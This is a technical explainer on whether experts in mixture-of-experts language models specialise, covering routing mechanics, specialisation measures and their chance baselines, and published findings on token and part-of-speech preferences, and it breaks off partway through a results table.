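# Do Experts in Sparse Language Models Specialise? The Evidence and How Far to Trust It

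## What is an expert, and what does it mean to say that it specialises?

A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) is a neural network that runs only part of itself for each input. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea to the early 1990s, when each "expert" was an entire network. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) instead put up to thousands of small experts inside one layer of a language model, and placing experts inside layers has since become the usual design. This design allows a model to be very large while using relatively little computation for each input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses 49 billion, about 3 per cent, for each token of text.

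The word "expert" suggests a division of labour, with one part of the network for law, say, and another for French. Shazeer and colleagues reported that their experts "tend to become highly specialized based on syntax and semantics". Later researchers have disagreed about how far this is true, partly because they use "specialise" to mean several things.

### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a feed-forward block transforms each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block with many, usually smaller ones, called experts. They have the same architecture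 but different weights, and calling them experts doesn't mean that any of them is good at a particular subject or task.

A further component, the router, selects the experts that run. For a token with hidden state x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router holds one vector for each expert and multiplies x with each of these vectors (a dot product). The result is one score per expert.
2. The router picks the k experts with the highest scores. The others do not run for this token.
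3. A softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one, gives each chosen expert i a routing weight g_i.
4. Each chosen expert computes its output E_i(x). The layer multiplies each output by its routing weight and adds the results: y = Σ g_i E_i(x).

The model then adds y to the incoming hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

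This example uses a toy layer with four experts and k = 2, and a token whose hidden state is x = (2, 1). Real hidden states have a thousand or more entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Expert | Router's vector | Score | Routing weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.62 | (1, 0) | (0.62, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.38 | (−1, 2) | (−0.38, 0.76) |
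| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0 | does not run | none |
| 4 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | does not run | none |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores. The softmax over these two gives expert 1 a weight of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 0.62 and expert 2 a weight of 0.38. The weighted sum is y = (0.24, 0.76), and the token leaves the layer with the hidden state (2.24, 1.76). A token with a different hidden state might go to experts 3 and 4.

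Models differ in when they apply the softmax. Shazeer and colleagues apply it after the router chooses the experts, as in the table. Fedus and colleagues describe a version that applies it to all the experts before the router discards any. With the four experts in the table, the two that remain would then have weights of 0.53 and 0.32, which do not add up to one.

### How engineers divide and train the experts

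In current models the experts are small and numerous. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed these fine-grained experts in *DeepSeekMoE*. They cut each expert into m smaller ones and let the router pick m times as many, which leaves the amount of computation unchanged. With 16 experts and k = 2, the router can choose from 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four and raising k to eight gives more than 4.4 billion combinations. Dai and colleagues also added a few shared experts, which run for every token. They meant these to hold knowledge needed for all tokens, so that the routed experts would not each have to store a copy.

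Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues described how this imbalance reinforces itself, as the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more. The remaining experts hardly train, and if the experts are on different chips, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers therefore use load balancing, which pushes the router during training to spread tokens evenly. One common form adds a penalty proportional to n Σ f_i P_i, where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. For four experts with k = 1, the expression equals 1 when use is perfectly even and 4 when every token goes to one expert with full confidence. The penalty depends on how many tokens each expert gets, not on which tokens they are.

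The rest of training does not assign subjects to experts either. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token, evaluates only the route that the router took, and that load balancing uses only aggregate statistics. Neither includes a term for subjects such as law or French. Developers adopt experts for efficiency, and any roles the experts develop are a by-product.

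The assignment of tokens to experts is not always learned. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function, a rule set before training, picks the experts from the token's identification number. Token counts in such a layer would show that a given token always goes to the same experts, but only because the hash function sends it there. The experts may still learn something useful about the tokens they receive, but this pattern is not evidence that they do.

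### Five claims under one word

Dai and colleagues use a strict definition of specialisation, in which each expert "acquires non-overlapping and focused knowledge". Other researchers use the word for a modest bias in the router's choices. Several distinct claims fall between these two uses. From weakest to strongest, they are routing bias, selectivity, distinct functional contribution, modularity and stability.

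*Routing bias* means that the router picks an expert more or less often for one class of inputs than for inputs in general. To show it, a researcher needs labelled text, a count of the router's choices, and an estimate of how large a difference would arise by chance. The usual summary is the lift, which is the expert's selection rate on the class divided by its overall rate. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early open model, describes a typical mild case in which one expert "slightly prefers code tokens" while most experts show no specialisation by domain.

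*Selectivity* concerns the mix of tokens an expert receives. An expert is selective for code if most of its tokens are code. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 500 are code, and a layer has 64 experts with k = 8. At an even load, each expert receives one token in eight, or 1,250. If one expert receives 125 of the code tokens, its selection rate on code is 25 per cent, twice its overall rate. That is a lift of 2, a clear bias towards code, yet code makes up only a tenth of the tokens this expert processes. Even if the router sent it every code token in the text, code would make up only 40 per cent of its tokens, because at an even load it would also receive 750 others. For a rare class, then, load balancing alone can prevent an expert from being selective, however strong its bias.

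The evidence for an expert's selectivity is the makeup of all the tokens it receives, measured on text with a realistic mix of inputs. Published figures often measure how much of a given token's use goes to an expert instead. For example, *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open research model of that name, lists tokens such as "GHz" and "pixels" for its experts, with a percentage for each token. These percentages can show where "GHz" goes, but not how much else the same expert receives. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that experts in six models serve several domains and still have routing preferences among them.

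*Distinct functional contribution* concerns what an expert does with the tokens it receives. In the toy layer, expert 1 has the larger routing weight, but its weighted output has length 0.62 and that of expert 2 has length 0.84, so expert 2 moves the hidden state further despite its lower score. An expert could receive only legal text and still output a vector close to zero. If it instead output the same vector as another expert, its contribution would be real but not distinct. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports something close to the first case, with some domain specialisation in the routing but most experts adding little to the final prediction. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good match. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choices with other sets of experts that used the same amount of compute in the same frozen models. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning,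 it consistently found better sets that the router had not picked.

Evidence that an expert contributes to the model's predictions has to come from intervention. The standard method is ablation, which means switching the expert off and measuring how much worse the model predicts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics could replace ablation, using five layers in each of three open models. For every statistic and layer, they sampled 200 token positions and ranked the experts active at each position by the statistic, such as overall frequency of use. They then switched off the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, and compared how much worse the model predicted. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not reliably have a larger effect in any of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer. The experts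 are also highly redundant. Removing seven of a token's eight active experts in OLMoE raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, a unit of prediction error, in the early and middle layers, and by 0.431 nats in the last layer.

This is good evidence against judging an expert's importance by how often it is used. But the statistics cover a whole corpus, not code or French separately, so an expert with a strong bias towards code might still matter more for code than for other text. Showing that would require ablating the expert on both, and ablating other experts for comparison.

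*Modularity* is the property that a group of experts can do its own job without the others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats functional specialisation as a matter of degree and modularity as its pronounced form. In experts, the two need opposite experiments. An ablation removes one expert to show whether the model needs it, while a test of modularity keeps a small group and removes the rest. An expert can be indispensable for mathematics but useless without many others. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) define modularity as "the independent use and composition of expert subsets" and run the second kind of test on a standard MoE. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores fell by about 10 percentage points. They explain that tokens within one text use different experts, so a whole task uses most of them.

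Experts are separate components of a model's architecture, but they may not be separate in function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained small networks made of two halves, each of which saw its own handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between the halves. On two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the possible connections remained. These networks are tiny and are not MoEs, so the threshold does not apply to experts, but the result shows that structural separation can coexist with almost no functional separation. Experts also add their outputs to one shared hidden state, which the next layer processes as a whole.

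*Stability* means that the same roles return when someone trains the model again with a new seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights and often the order of the data). Roles may not be stable, because the experts differ only by chance at the start of training and the loop that Shazeer and colleagues described can amplify small early advantages. A different seed might therefore lead the experts to divide the work differently. Establishing stability requires at least two training runs and a way of pairing their experts. Expert numbers can't provide the pairing because they are arbitrary, since swapping experts 3 and 17 together with their router vectors doesn't change what the model computes. The pairing also needs a baseline, because a search for the best match will find some resemblance even between unrelated experts.

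Stability is at the top of the list because the strong claim, that models develop the same nameable modules in every training run, requires it in addition to everything else. But a weaker property can also be stable. A slight bias towards punctuation might recur in every run, even if a neat division into modules changes each time.

### Whether people can describe what an expert does

Interpretability is a separate question from all five. An expert is interpretable, as the term is used here, if a short human description predicts its behaviour on new text. The test is to write a description from one set of examples, such as "closes brackets in mathematical formulas", and see whether someone who has only that description can tell which passages in another set activate the expert. Some definitions include interpretability in specialisation. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*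 (2021), for example, requires sub-tasks that humans can comprehend, each located in its own group of neurons. It is safer to keep the two separate, because an expert might make a large, distinct and repeatable contribution that no short phrase captures, and a phrase might predict very well when the router picks an expert whose output hardly changes anything.

Zhou and colleagues call the nature of expert specialisation "controversial", and published conclusions about it differ. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) wrote and tested descriptions of hundreds of experts and concluded that experts "function as fine-grained task experts". In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the routing goes to the same small group of experts in every subject and concluded that specialisation is "far less pervasive than commonly believed".

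## How is specialisation measured, and how much would chance produce?

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same routing data because they use different measures and baselines. The usual measures all start from a table of how many tokens of each class the router sent to each expert. They generally leave out the routing weights, so an expert that supplies 2 per cent of a layer's weighted sum counts as much as one that supplies 90 per cent.

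### Six measures on one example

This example uses the same kind of layer as before, with 64 experts, k = 8 and an even load, so the router chooses each expert for 12.5 per cent of tokens. This time code makes up 10 per cent of the text, and the router again chooses one particular expert for 25 per cent of code tokens. In 10,000 tokens, this expert receives 250 of the 1,000 code tokens and 1,000 of the 9,000 others.

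| Measure | Formula | Value for this expert |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate on a class (r_c) | class tokens sent to the expert / all class tokens | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |
| Lift | r_c / r, where r is the selection rate on all tokens | 0.25 / 0.125 = 2 |
| Share of the expert's tokens that belong to the class | r_c × p / r, where p is the class's share of the text | 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.125 = 20% |
| Mutual information | Σ P(e, c) log₂ [P(e, c) / (P(e) P(c))], summed over chosen or not (e) and code or not (c) | 0.0095 bits |
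| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the layer's average | ½ D(S, M) + ½ D(Q, M), where M = ½ (S + Q) and D(S, M) = Σ S(c) log₂ [S(c) / M(c)] | 0.014 bits |
| Overlap of most-used sets | experts on both top-m lists / m | compares two classes, so it has no value for one expert |

An expert's selection rate on a class does not account for how many tokens the expert handles overall. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which proposes a new router, reports that in a model with 16 experts per layer, one expert handles 78 per cent of code tokens and another handles 71 per cent of proper nouns. The two experts did differ in that sample, since the first can have received at most 29 per cent of the proper nouns. But the sample was 10,000 tokens of ordinary web text. If 1 per cent of them were code, the first expert received 78 code tokens. If the load was also even, it processed 625 tokens in total,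 and only an eighth of them were code.

Lift corrects for r, the share of all tokens that the expert receives. Its maximum is 1/r, because an expert cannot receive more than all of a class. That maximum is 8 in the example but 4 in an evenly loaded layer that sends each token to two of eight experts, so lifts from different models are not directly comparable.

The share measures selectivity, which is again low here even though the lift is 2. Both figures also depend on the test text. If half the text were code and the router behaved as before, the share would rise from 20 to 69 per cent and the lift would fall from 2 to 1.4. A benchmark with equal amounts of each subject can therefore make an expert look much more selective than it is on ordinary text.

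Mutual information measures how much knowing whether the expert ran reduces uncertainty about whether the token is code. That uncertainty starts at 0.47 bits, and knowing whether this expert ran removes about 2 per cent of it. A researcher can also compute mutual information for a whole layer, using the full set of chosen experts. The result may be high even if no single expert is selective, because many weak preferences add up.

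The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the mix of classes among the expert's tokens (S) with the layer's average mix (Q). In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The example expert scores 0.014, and an expert that received every code token, so that code made up 80 per cent of its load, would score 0.40. Herbst and colleagues use this measure with categories of vocabulary in place of code and non-code. Their layer average gives each expert the same weight however many tokens it processed, so when experts' loads are uneven, it differs from the mix in the text. The divergence does not show which classes account for the difference between S and Q.

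Researchers also use the same formula to compare how two kinds of text spread over the experts. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) does this for a 35-billion-parameter model, with 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code. The divergence averages 0.258 nats and rises from 0.135 in the first layer to 0.338 in layer 39. The maximum in nats is 0.69 instead of 1, so the average is about 37 per cent of the maximum.

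Overlap between lists of the most-used experts is easier to picture but discards more information, because it counts an expert just inside the cutoff fully and ignores one just outside it. The same paper finds that the 64 experts most used on Wikipedia text and the 64 most used on code overlap by 0.164, against 0.250 for random sets. The 0.250 baseline is correct if overlap means the shared fraction of each list, because 64 is a quarter of the 256 experts. Under another common definition, the Jaccard index (experts on both lists divided by experts on either), random lists would overlap by about 0.14, so 0.164 would be slightly above chance.

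Load balancing can push the overlap below chance even when experts' preferences are tiny, so such an overlap is not strong evidence of a division of labour. Suppose a model's data were half prose and half code, and its load were perfectly even. An expert that received slightly more than its share of the prose would have to receive slightly less than its share of the code. The experts used most on prose would then be those used least on code, and the overlap would be zero however small the preferences were. The effect is weaker in real training data, which has many domains, but the divergence is still better evidence here than the overlap.

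High overlap in expert use also needs a baseline for comparison. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found about 60 per cent overlap even between entirely different questions. Overlap between separately trained models is meaningless until someone has matched their experts, so *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) does not report what share of routing decisions differ between runs with different seeds.

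### Uniform routing and the expert's overall use

The weakest baseline is uniform routing, under which every expert receives the same share of every class. *DBES* (2026), a set of measures for comparing large MoEs, scores specialisation by how strongly the tokens of one domain concentrate on a few experts. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026), which proposes another new router, uses a similar score for parts of speech, S = 1 − H / log₂ E. Here E is the number of experts, and H is the entropy of one part of speech over them, which measures how evenly its tokens are spread. S is 0 if the tokens spread evenly and 1 if they all go to one expert.

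These scores do not distinguish an expert that receives many nouns from one that receives many tokens of every kind. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, trained small models with eight experts per layer and no load balancing. The busiest expert in a layer received 45.3 per cent of the routed tokens on average, 3.6 times the even share (12.5 per cent). At that load, it would have received 3.6 times its even share of nouns, code and commas even if routing had not depended on content. The normalised entropy of overall use in these models (H / log₂ E over all tokens) averaged 0.617, so a class of tokens drawn at random would have scored S = 0.38.

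The remedy is to compare how much an expert is used on a class with how much it is used overall, as lift does, or to subtract the value of S for all tokens from its value for the class. *Beyond Magnitude* reports higher scores for its own router than for a standard one in every part of speech it plots. This is evidence of more specialisation only if overall use is about as evenly spread across experts in both routers.

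A stricter test compares the chosen experts with others that carry a similar load. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) uses this test to check whether the experts on a token's route suit the token better than the alternatives. When the test replaced the whole route with one of five others of similar load, it favoured the router's choice of first expert in all nine comparisons but went against its choice of later expert in all 39. When the test kept the preceding part of the route fixed and changed only the later expert, all 39 comparisons favoured the router's choice. A baseline that changes both the later expert and the route before it can therefore reverse the result.

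### Sampling noise

Even if an expert does not specialise, its selection rate on a class of tokens will differ somewhat from its overall rate, r, by chance. If the class has N independent tokens, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(r (1 − r) / N). In the example, an expert that does not specialise would receive 125 of the 1,000 code tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The actual count was 250, which is 12 standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

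Large lifts arise by chance more often when a class is rare. If a class has only 40 tokens, an expert that does not specialise would receive 5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. It would receive 10 or more, a lift of at least 2, about 2.3 per cent of the time.

Divergence and mutual information are also biased upwards by noise, because both are zero when there is no preference and can't go below zero. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the expected value under chance is roughly (m − 1) / (8 N ln 2) bits, where m is the number of categories and N here is the number of tokens the expert received. With 1,250 tokens and 100 categories, this is 0.014 bits. An expert with no preference would therefore score as much on average on 100 categories as the code-biased expert scores on two.

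Herbst and colleagues correct for sampling noise by simulating a "random expert" that draws the same number of tokens as the real one from the layer's average mix. They subtract its expected score from the real score. This is the right baseline for such noise, and few other papers include one. The subtraction removes the average effect of noise but not the scatter around that average, so the highest scores in a layer may still be partly due to chance.

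### An untrained router

The next baseline is harder to beat, because even an untrained router can separate classes of tokens. The router's scores are dot products with the hidden state, so a small change in the hidden state changes each score only a little. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a bound of this kind that holds for any router weight matrix, learned or random. If code tokens have similar hidden states, any linear router will tend to send them to the same experts.

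Suppose a router sends each token to one of two experts (k = 1), and the two router vectors are random, with independent entries from the same normal distribution. Two tokens then go to the same expert with probability 1 − θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between their hidden states. This probability is 83 per cent at 30 degrees and falls to 50 per cent, which is chance, at 90 degrees. With more experts, the probability for a given angle is lower but still above chance for similar tokens. A lift of 2 for code could therefore come from similar hidden states alone.

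Two groups have trained language models with random routers. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) used models with four experts per layer and k = 2, and either trained the router, froze it at its random starting weights, or redrew its weights at every step. Mohamud and colleagues ran a similar comparison with eight experts, but their redrawn version used fresh random scores unrelated to the token. The table shows Fan and colleagues' results in the first column of figures and Mohamud and colleagues' in the second. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

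| Router | Perplexity on OpenWebText, 4 experts | Perplexity on WikiText, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 22.63 | 26.7 |
| Random, then frozen | 22.69 | 27.0 |
| Redrawn at every step | 26.88 | 34.6 |

The frozen router does almost as well as the learned one, while constant redrawing is clearly harmful. The model seems to need a consistent assignment, and learning that assignment in the router adds little at this scale. The frozen and learned routers also spread tokens across experts in a similar way. In Mohamud and colleagues' models, the busiest expert received 44.9 per cent of routed tokens under the frozen router and 45.3 per cent under the learned one, and the normalised entropies were 0.648 and 0.617. These are small models, and Fan and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with other seeds, so small differences between the figures mean little.

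However, a frozen router is not a baseline without learning, because, as Fan and colleagues point out, the rest of the model can adapt its hidden states so that the fixed random matrix sends tokens to suitable experts. The initial assignment of tokens to experts also does not simply persist in ordinary training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tracked routing in models with 64 experts and found that, at the start of training, successive checkpoints agreed on routing at close to the chance level of 1/64.

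Neither group reports lift, or any other measure by class of token, for its frozen routers, and there appears to be no published measurement of this kind on a wholly untrained language model. It is therefore unknown how much of a reported preference for code or punctuation a random router would reproduce. Finding out would take little compute, since it needs no training. A researcher could multiply the hidden states of a released model by random matrices of the same size as its routers, record which experts would score highest, and compute the same measures on the same labelled text.

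Mohamud and colleagues also report a pattern that follows at least partly from their router's design. The router has no weights and uses some entries of the hidden state directly as scores. When they plotted these entries and coloured each token by its highest-scoring expert, the experts formed clearer regions than in a plot of other entries. They interpret this as routing structure that the model has learned to place there. But the plotted entries also determine the colours, so some separation would appear even in an untrained model.

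### Hash routing

Hash routing, which DeepSeek-V4 uses in its first few layers, also provides a baseline. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the router with a lookup table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to one expert. The simplest version assigns tokens at random. Because a few tokens are very common, this leaves some experts much busier than others. Another version balances the load by assigning the most frequent tokens first, each to the expert with the lightest load so far.

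In token lists like those in the OLMoE report, every percentage for such a layer would be 100. Hashing can also make an expert appear to specialise in a whole class of tokens. Suppose commas make up 4 per cent of a text and all punctuation 10 per cent, and a random hash spreads the vocabulary over 64 experts. The expert that gets the comma also gets about a sixty-fourth of everything else, or 1.5 per cent of the text. About 74 per cent of its tokens are then punctuation, a lift of 7.4, even though the hash takes no account of punctuation. The same happens with conjunctions, articles and other classes in which a few words account for most of the uses. *Beyond Magnitude* finds its largest gains in classes of this kind, including conjunctions, determiners and pronouns.

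Showing specialisation beyond this baseline requires evidence that routing depends on more than the identity of each token. One test is whether the router sends the same token to different experts in different contexts, for example the word "for" in a sentence and in a line of Python. Another is to shuffle the class labels among vocabulary items of similar frequency and recompute the measure. If the expert's lift is no higher for real conjunctions than for random sets of equally common words, grammatical class does not explain the lift.

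Models trained with hash routing work well, so it is a realistic baseline, and a model's good performance is not evidence that its experts have learned meaningful specialisms. On Reddit comments, with one layer of 64 experts, Roller and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 23.16 with hash routing. This was better than the 23.65 of the Switch Transformer, whose learned router picks one expert per token, and the 24.90 of a model without experts. The Switch Transformer did slightly better than hash routing with five layers of 16 experts (23.00 against 23.21), and also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,000 tokens (31.76 against 32.32). Fedus and colleagues include hash routing among three methods whose prediction error fell as researchers added experts.

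Roller and colleagues also tried giving each expert a cluster of similar tokens, which is closer to the popular idea of a specialist. Perplexity rose to 23.90, compared with 23.22 for a random assignment. When they instead spread each cluster over all the experts, perplexity was 23.17. They suggest that a model needs separate parameters mainly to make fine distinctions between similar tokens. If so, dividing tokens by similarity may be slightly worse for prediction than dividing them arbitrarily.

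*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It mixes clearly separable domains and uses a reference router that assigns tokens to experts by domain, treating tokens that occur in every domain differently. This router outperformed every learned method in the comparison. The two results are compatible because the first concerns similar vocabulary items, while this one concerns whole domains chosen for being easy to separate. The reference router also provides an upper reference point for specialisation, alongside the lower ones from chance.

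### Picking the best of a thousand experts

Papers often illustrate specialisation with a few striking experts, and a model with 16 layers of 64 experts provides 1,024 candidates. For the rare class with 40 tokens, each unspecialised expert had a 2.3 per cent chance of showing a lift of 2 or more. Among 1,024 such experts, about 23 would reach that level by chance, and the highest lift would typically be around 2.6. Searching 20 rare classes gives more than 20,000 pairs of expert and class, so the highest lift would typically be greater still.

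This problem also affects comparisons between kinds of model. Herbst and colleagues, for instance, compare the best expert of an MoE with the best layer of a dense model (one without experts), so the MoE's best is picked from many more candidates.

A simple protection against luck is to choose the expert on one half of the documents and report its lift on the other half, where an expert that only seemed to specialise by chance will fall back towards a lift of 1. Another is to show every expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses individual experts only as illustrations and examines a whole layer's routing across the parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. It takes the layer-wide distribution as evidence that the experts' domains do not coincide with those parts.

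### Counting the tokens of one document as independent

The formula for sampling noise assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are correlated. A Python file may contain the word "self" 50 times, and the router will probably send most of these to the same experts. The usual correction divides the number of tokens by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between the router's choices for two tokens from the same document.

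Suppose the 1,000 code tokens in the example come from ten files of 100 tokens each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then 10.9, so the sample is worth about 92 independent tokens. If all 1,000 tokens were independent, an expert that does not specialise would have a lift between 0.84 and 1.16 in 95 per cent of samples. With the correction, the range is 0.46 to 1.54. Chance could therefore easily produce a lift of 1.4, which would look like very strong evidence of specialisation without the correction.

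Researchers can avoid the problem by treating the document as the unit, for example by resampling whole documents or shuffling labels between them. They can also take fewer tokens from each document. Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions of experts on one 32-token snippet per document, so their two million tokens came from some 62,500 documents. But their random expert draws every token independently, so it may underestimate the noise. A large sample from a single source has a related weakness. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* uses half a million tokens of Wikipedia text, enough to measure the routing for that corpus very precisely, but part of the difference from code may be due to Wikipedia's formatting and not to prose in general.

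### Comparing coarse and fine categories

Suppose that 20 per cent of a layer's tokens are punctuation, half commas and half full stops. Punctuation also makes up 20 per cent of one expert's tokens, but all of it is commas. If the only categories are "punctuation" and "other", the expert's distribution matches the layer's exactly, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is 0. If commas and full stops are separate categories, the divergence is 0.06 bits.

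This follows from the data-processing inequality. If a coin flip decides whether a token is drawn from the expert's mix or from the layer's average mix, the divergence in bits is the information that the token's category gives about the flip. Merging two categories can only discard information, so it never raises the divergence. The rule is exact for true distributions and nested categories, where each coarse category is a union of fine ones.

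A higher score on fine categories is therefore not, by itself, evidence that experts have fine-grained roles. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters and found that scores for the tokens that late-layer experts promote were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. For an expert that closes brackets in mathematical formulas, the score rises from 0.049 to 0.349. They take this as support for the view that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Their clusters come from separate runs of the clustering algorithm and are not nested, so the inequality does not hold exactly, and in one of their case studies a score dips from 0.186 to 0.176 between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. But scores would still tend to rise with the number of clusters, whether or not experts had narrow roles.

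Hash routing shows that such a rise may mean little. An expert assigned a random sixty-fourth of the vocabulary receives no tokens from many of the 5,000 small clusters, so its routing score on them is high. It receives some tokens from each of the 10 large clusters, so its score there is much lower. The expert handles a narrow set of tokens but has no particular task. A fairer test would merge the 5,000 clusters into 10 groups twice, once by similarity of meaning and once at random. If an expert is a broad domain specialist, it should keep much more of its score when the clusters are merged by meaning than when they are merged at random.

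## Do experts specialise in kinds of words and symbols?

Researchers most often report that experts specialise in kinds of tokens, such as punctuation, numbers or verbs. The early evidence consists of token lists for a few hand-picked experts. Later studies measured whole layers and tried to determine whether the router responds to grammar, to meaning, or only to which token it receives.

### The early examples

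Shazeer and colleagues took their examples from an English–French translation model with 2,048 experts in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. For each of three experts, they sorted the tokens of a training batch by routing weight and printed the top ten with the words around them. The list for expert 381 included "researchers" and "innovation", and the list for expert 2004 included "rapidly", "swiftly" and "quick". The list for expert 752 had the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "assume a leadership".

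The choice of expert 752 must depend on context, because "a" is too common in English for one expert to receive every instance. The model uses four experts per token, so at an even load each expert receives only one token in 512. But the ten highest-weighted tokens are a small and extreme sample of what an expert receives. A batch had about 16,000 words per GPU on up to 64 GPUs, so an expert could receive around a thousand source tokens, and the other 990 might look quite different.

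Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, listed the tokens an expert received most often instead, which is better evidence of what it usually processes. Their 44-billion-parameter model had one layer of 128 experts, and during training an algorithm gave every expert exactly the same number of tokens. One expert's five most frequent input tokens were "is", "was", "be", "been" and "were". Another's were "his", "'s", "its", "their" and "our", and a third mostly received single capital letters. They concluded that the model mainly picks experts using "fairly superficial signals". Their table covers 21 experts, and they write that for many of the others the choice depends on longer context and is harder to visualise. They don't report what share of an expert's tokens the top five make up.

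The ST-MoE models, released in 2022, have an encoder and a decoder, which writes the output. Their developers passed a batch of text through one of the models and checked by hand which experts received which words and symbols. In the encoder, they found experts that mainly received punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, numbers, or words for colour and position. Their table has 11 entries, while the encoder has 192 experts (six layers of 32). They say they picked these cases out from many others with no clear pattern, but do not say how many there were of either kind.

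They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder, and one measurement supports this contrast with the encoder. The model learns by filling in blanks marked with special placeholder tokens, and they used entropy to measure how evenly these tokens were spread over the experts. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 nats in the encoder's layers and 3.4 in all the decoder's layers, while a uniform spread would give 3.5. An entropy of 1.2 nats corresponds to an even spread over about three experts, and 3.4 nats to an even spread over about 30.

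The decoder result may be partly due to load balancing. Placeholders make up a larger share of the decoder's tokens than of the encoder's, and no expert can take most of a very common token if the load has to stay even. The developers suggest that the decoder's experts also have less variety to divide, because of this larger share and because the decoder routes its tokens in smaller groups. The measurement covers only placeholders, so the evidence on verbs or punctuation in the decoder comes from inspection by eye. Most current language models consist of a decoder alone, but they learn by predicting the next token instead of filling in blanks, and later studies did find token preferences in them.

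### Token identity

*OpenMoE* proposed that such lists arise because the router responds mostly to the token itself and hardly at all to its context. The paper calls this context-independent specialisation. In the model's third MoE layer, "ed" and "an" each went mostly to a few fixed experts, even though "ed" ends many different words and "an" occurs both as an article and as part of "another". To check whether these examples were typical, the paper also measured how unevenly each token with more than 128 occurrences was spread over the experts. Most tokens were spread fairly unevenly, more so than positions in the text were.

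Related tokens also shared experts. "Can", "will" and "would" were all among the ten tokens most often routed to one expert, and "have", "has" and "had" among those most often routed to another. Random hash routing would scatter these auxiliary verbs across the experts.

The report's full list of top tokens contradicts its strongest claim, that a given token always goes to the same expert whatever the context. The router picks only two experts per token, yet the line break is among the ten most frequent tokens of more than 20 of the 32 experts. A very common token can be in an expert's top ten even if that expert receives only a small share of its occurrences, so the line break may still go to some experts more often than others. Even when a token goes mostly to "a few" experts, context could affect which of them it goes to.

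The same analysis found clear context-independent routing in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer. *OpenMoE* suggests that Mixtral's developers probably started from a trained dense model, whose hidden states already contained information beyond the identity of each token.

### Parts of speech

A router that groups related tokens may group them by part of speech. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested this on six models with 5,000 random English sentences, or about 116,000 tokens. They labelled each token with the part of speech of its word. The router in each model picks k experts per token. For each layer and part of speech, they found the k experts that received the most tokens of that class and computed the share of the class's routing that went to those experts. The table gives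 this share, averaged over layers and 13 parts of speech, and the share under uniform routing (k divided by the number of experts). The last column gives the accuracy of a small network that they trained to predict a token's part of speech from the experts that processed it in all layers.

| Model | Experts per token | Share to the top k | Uniform share | Ratio | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
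| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 3.9 | 0.89 |
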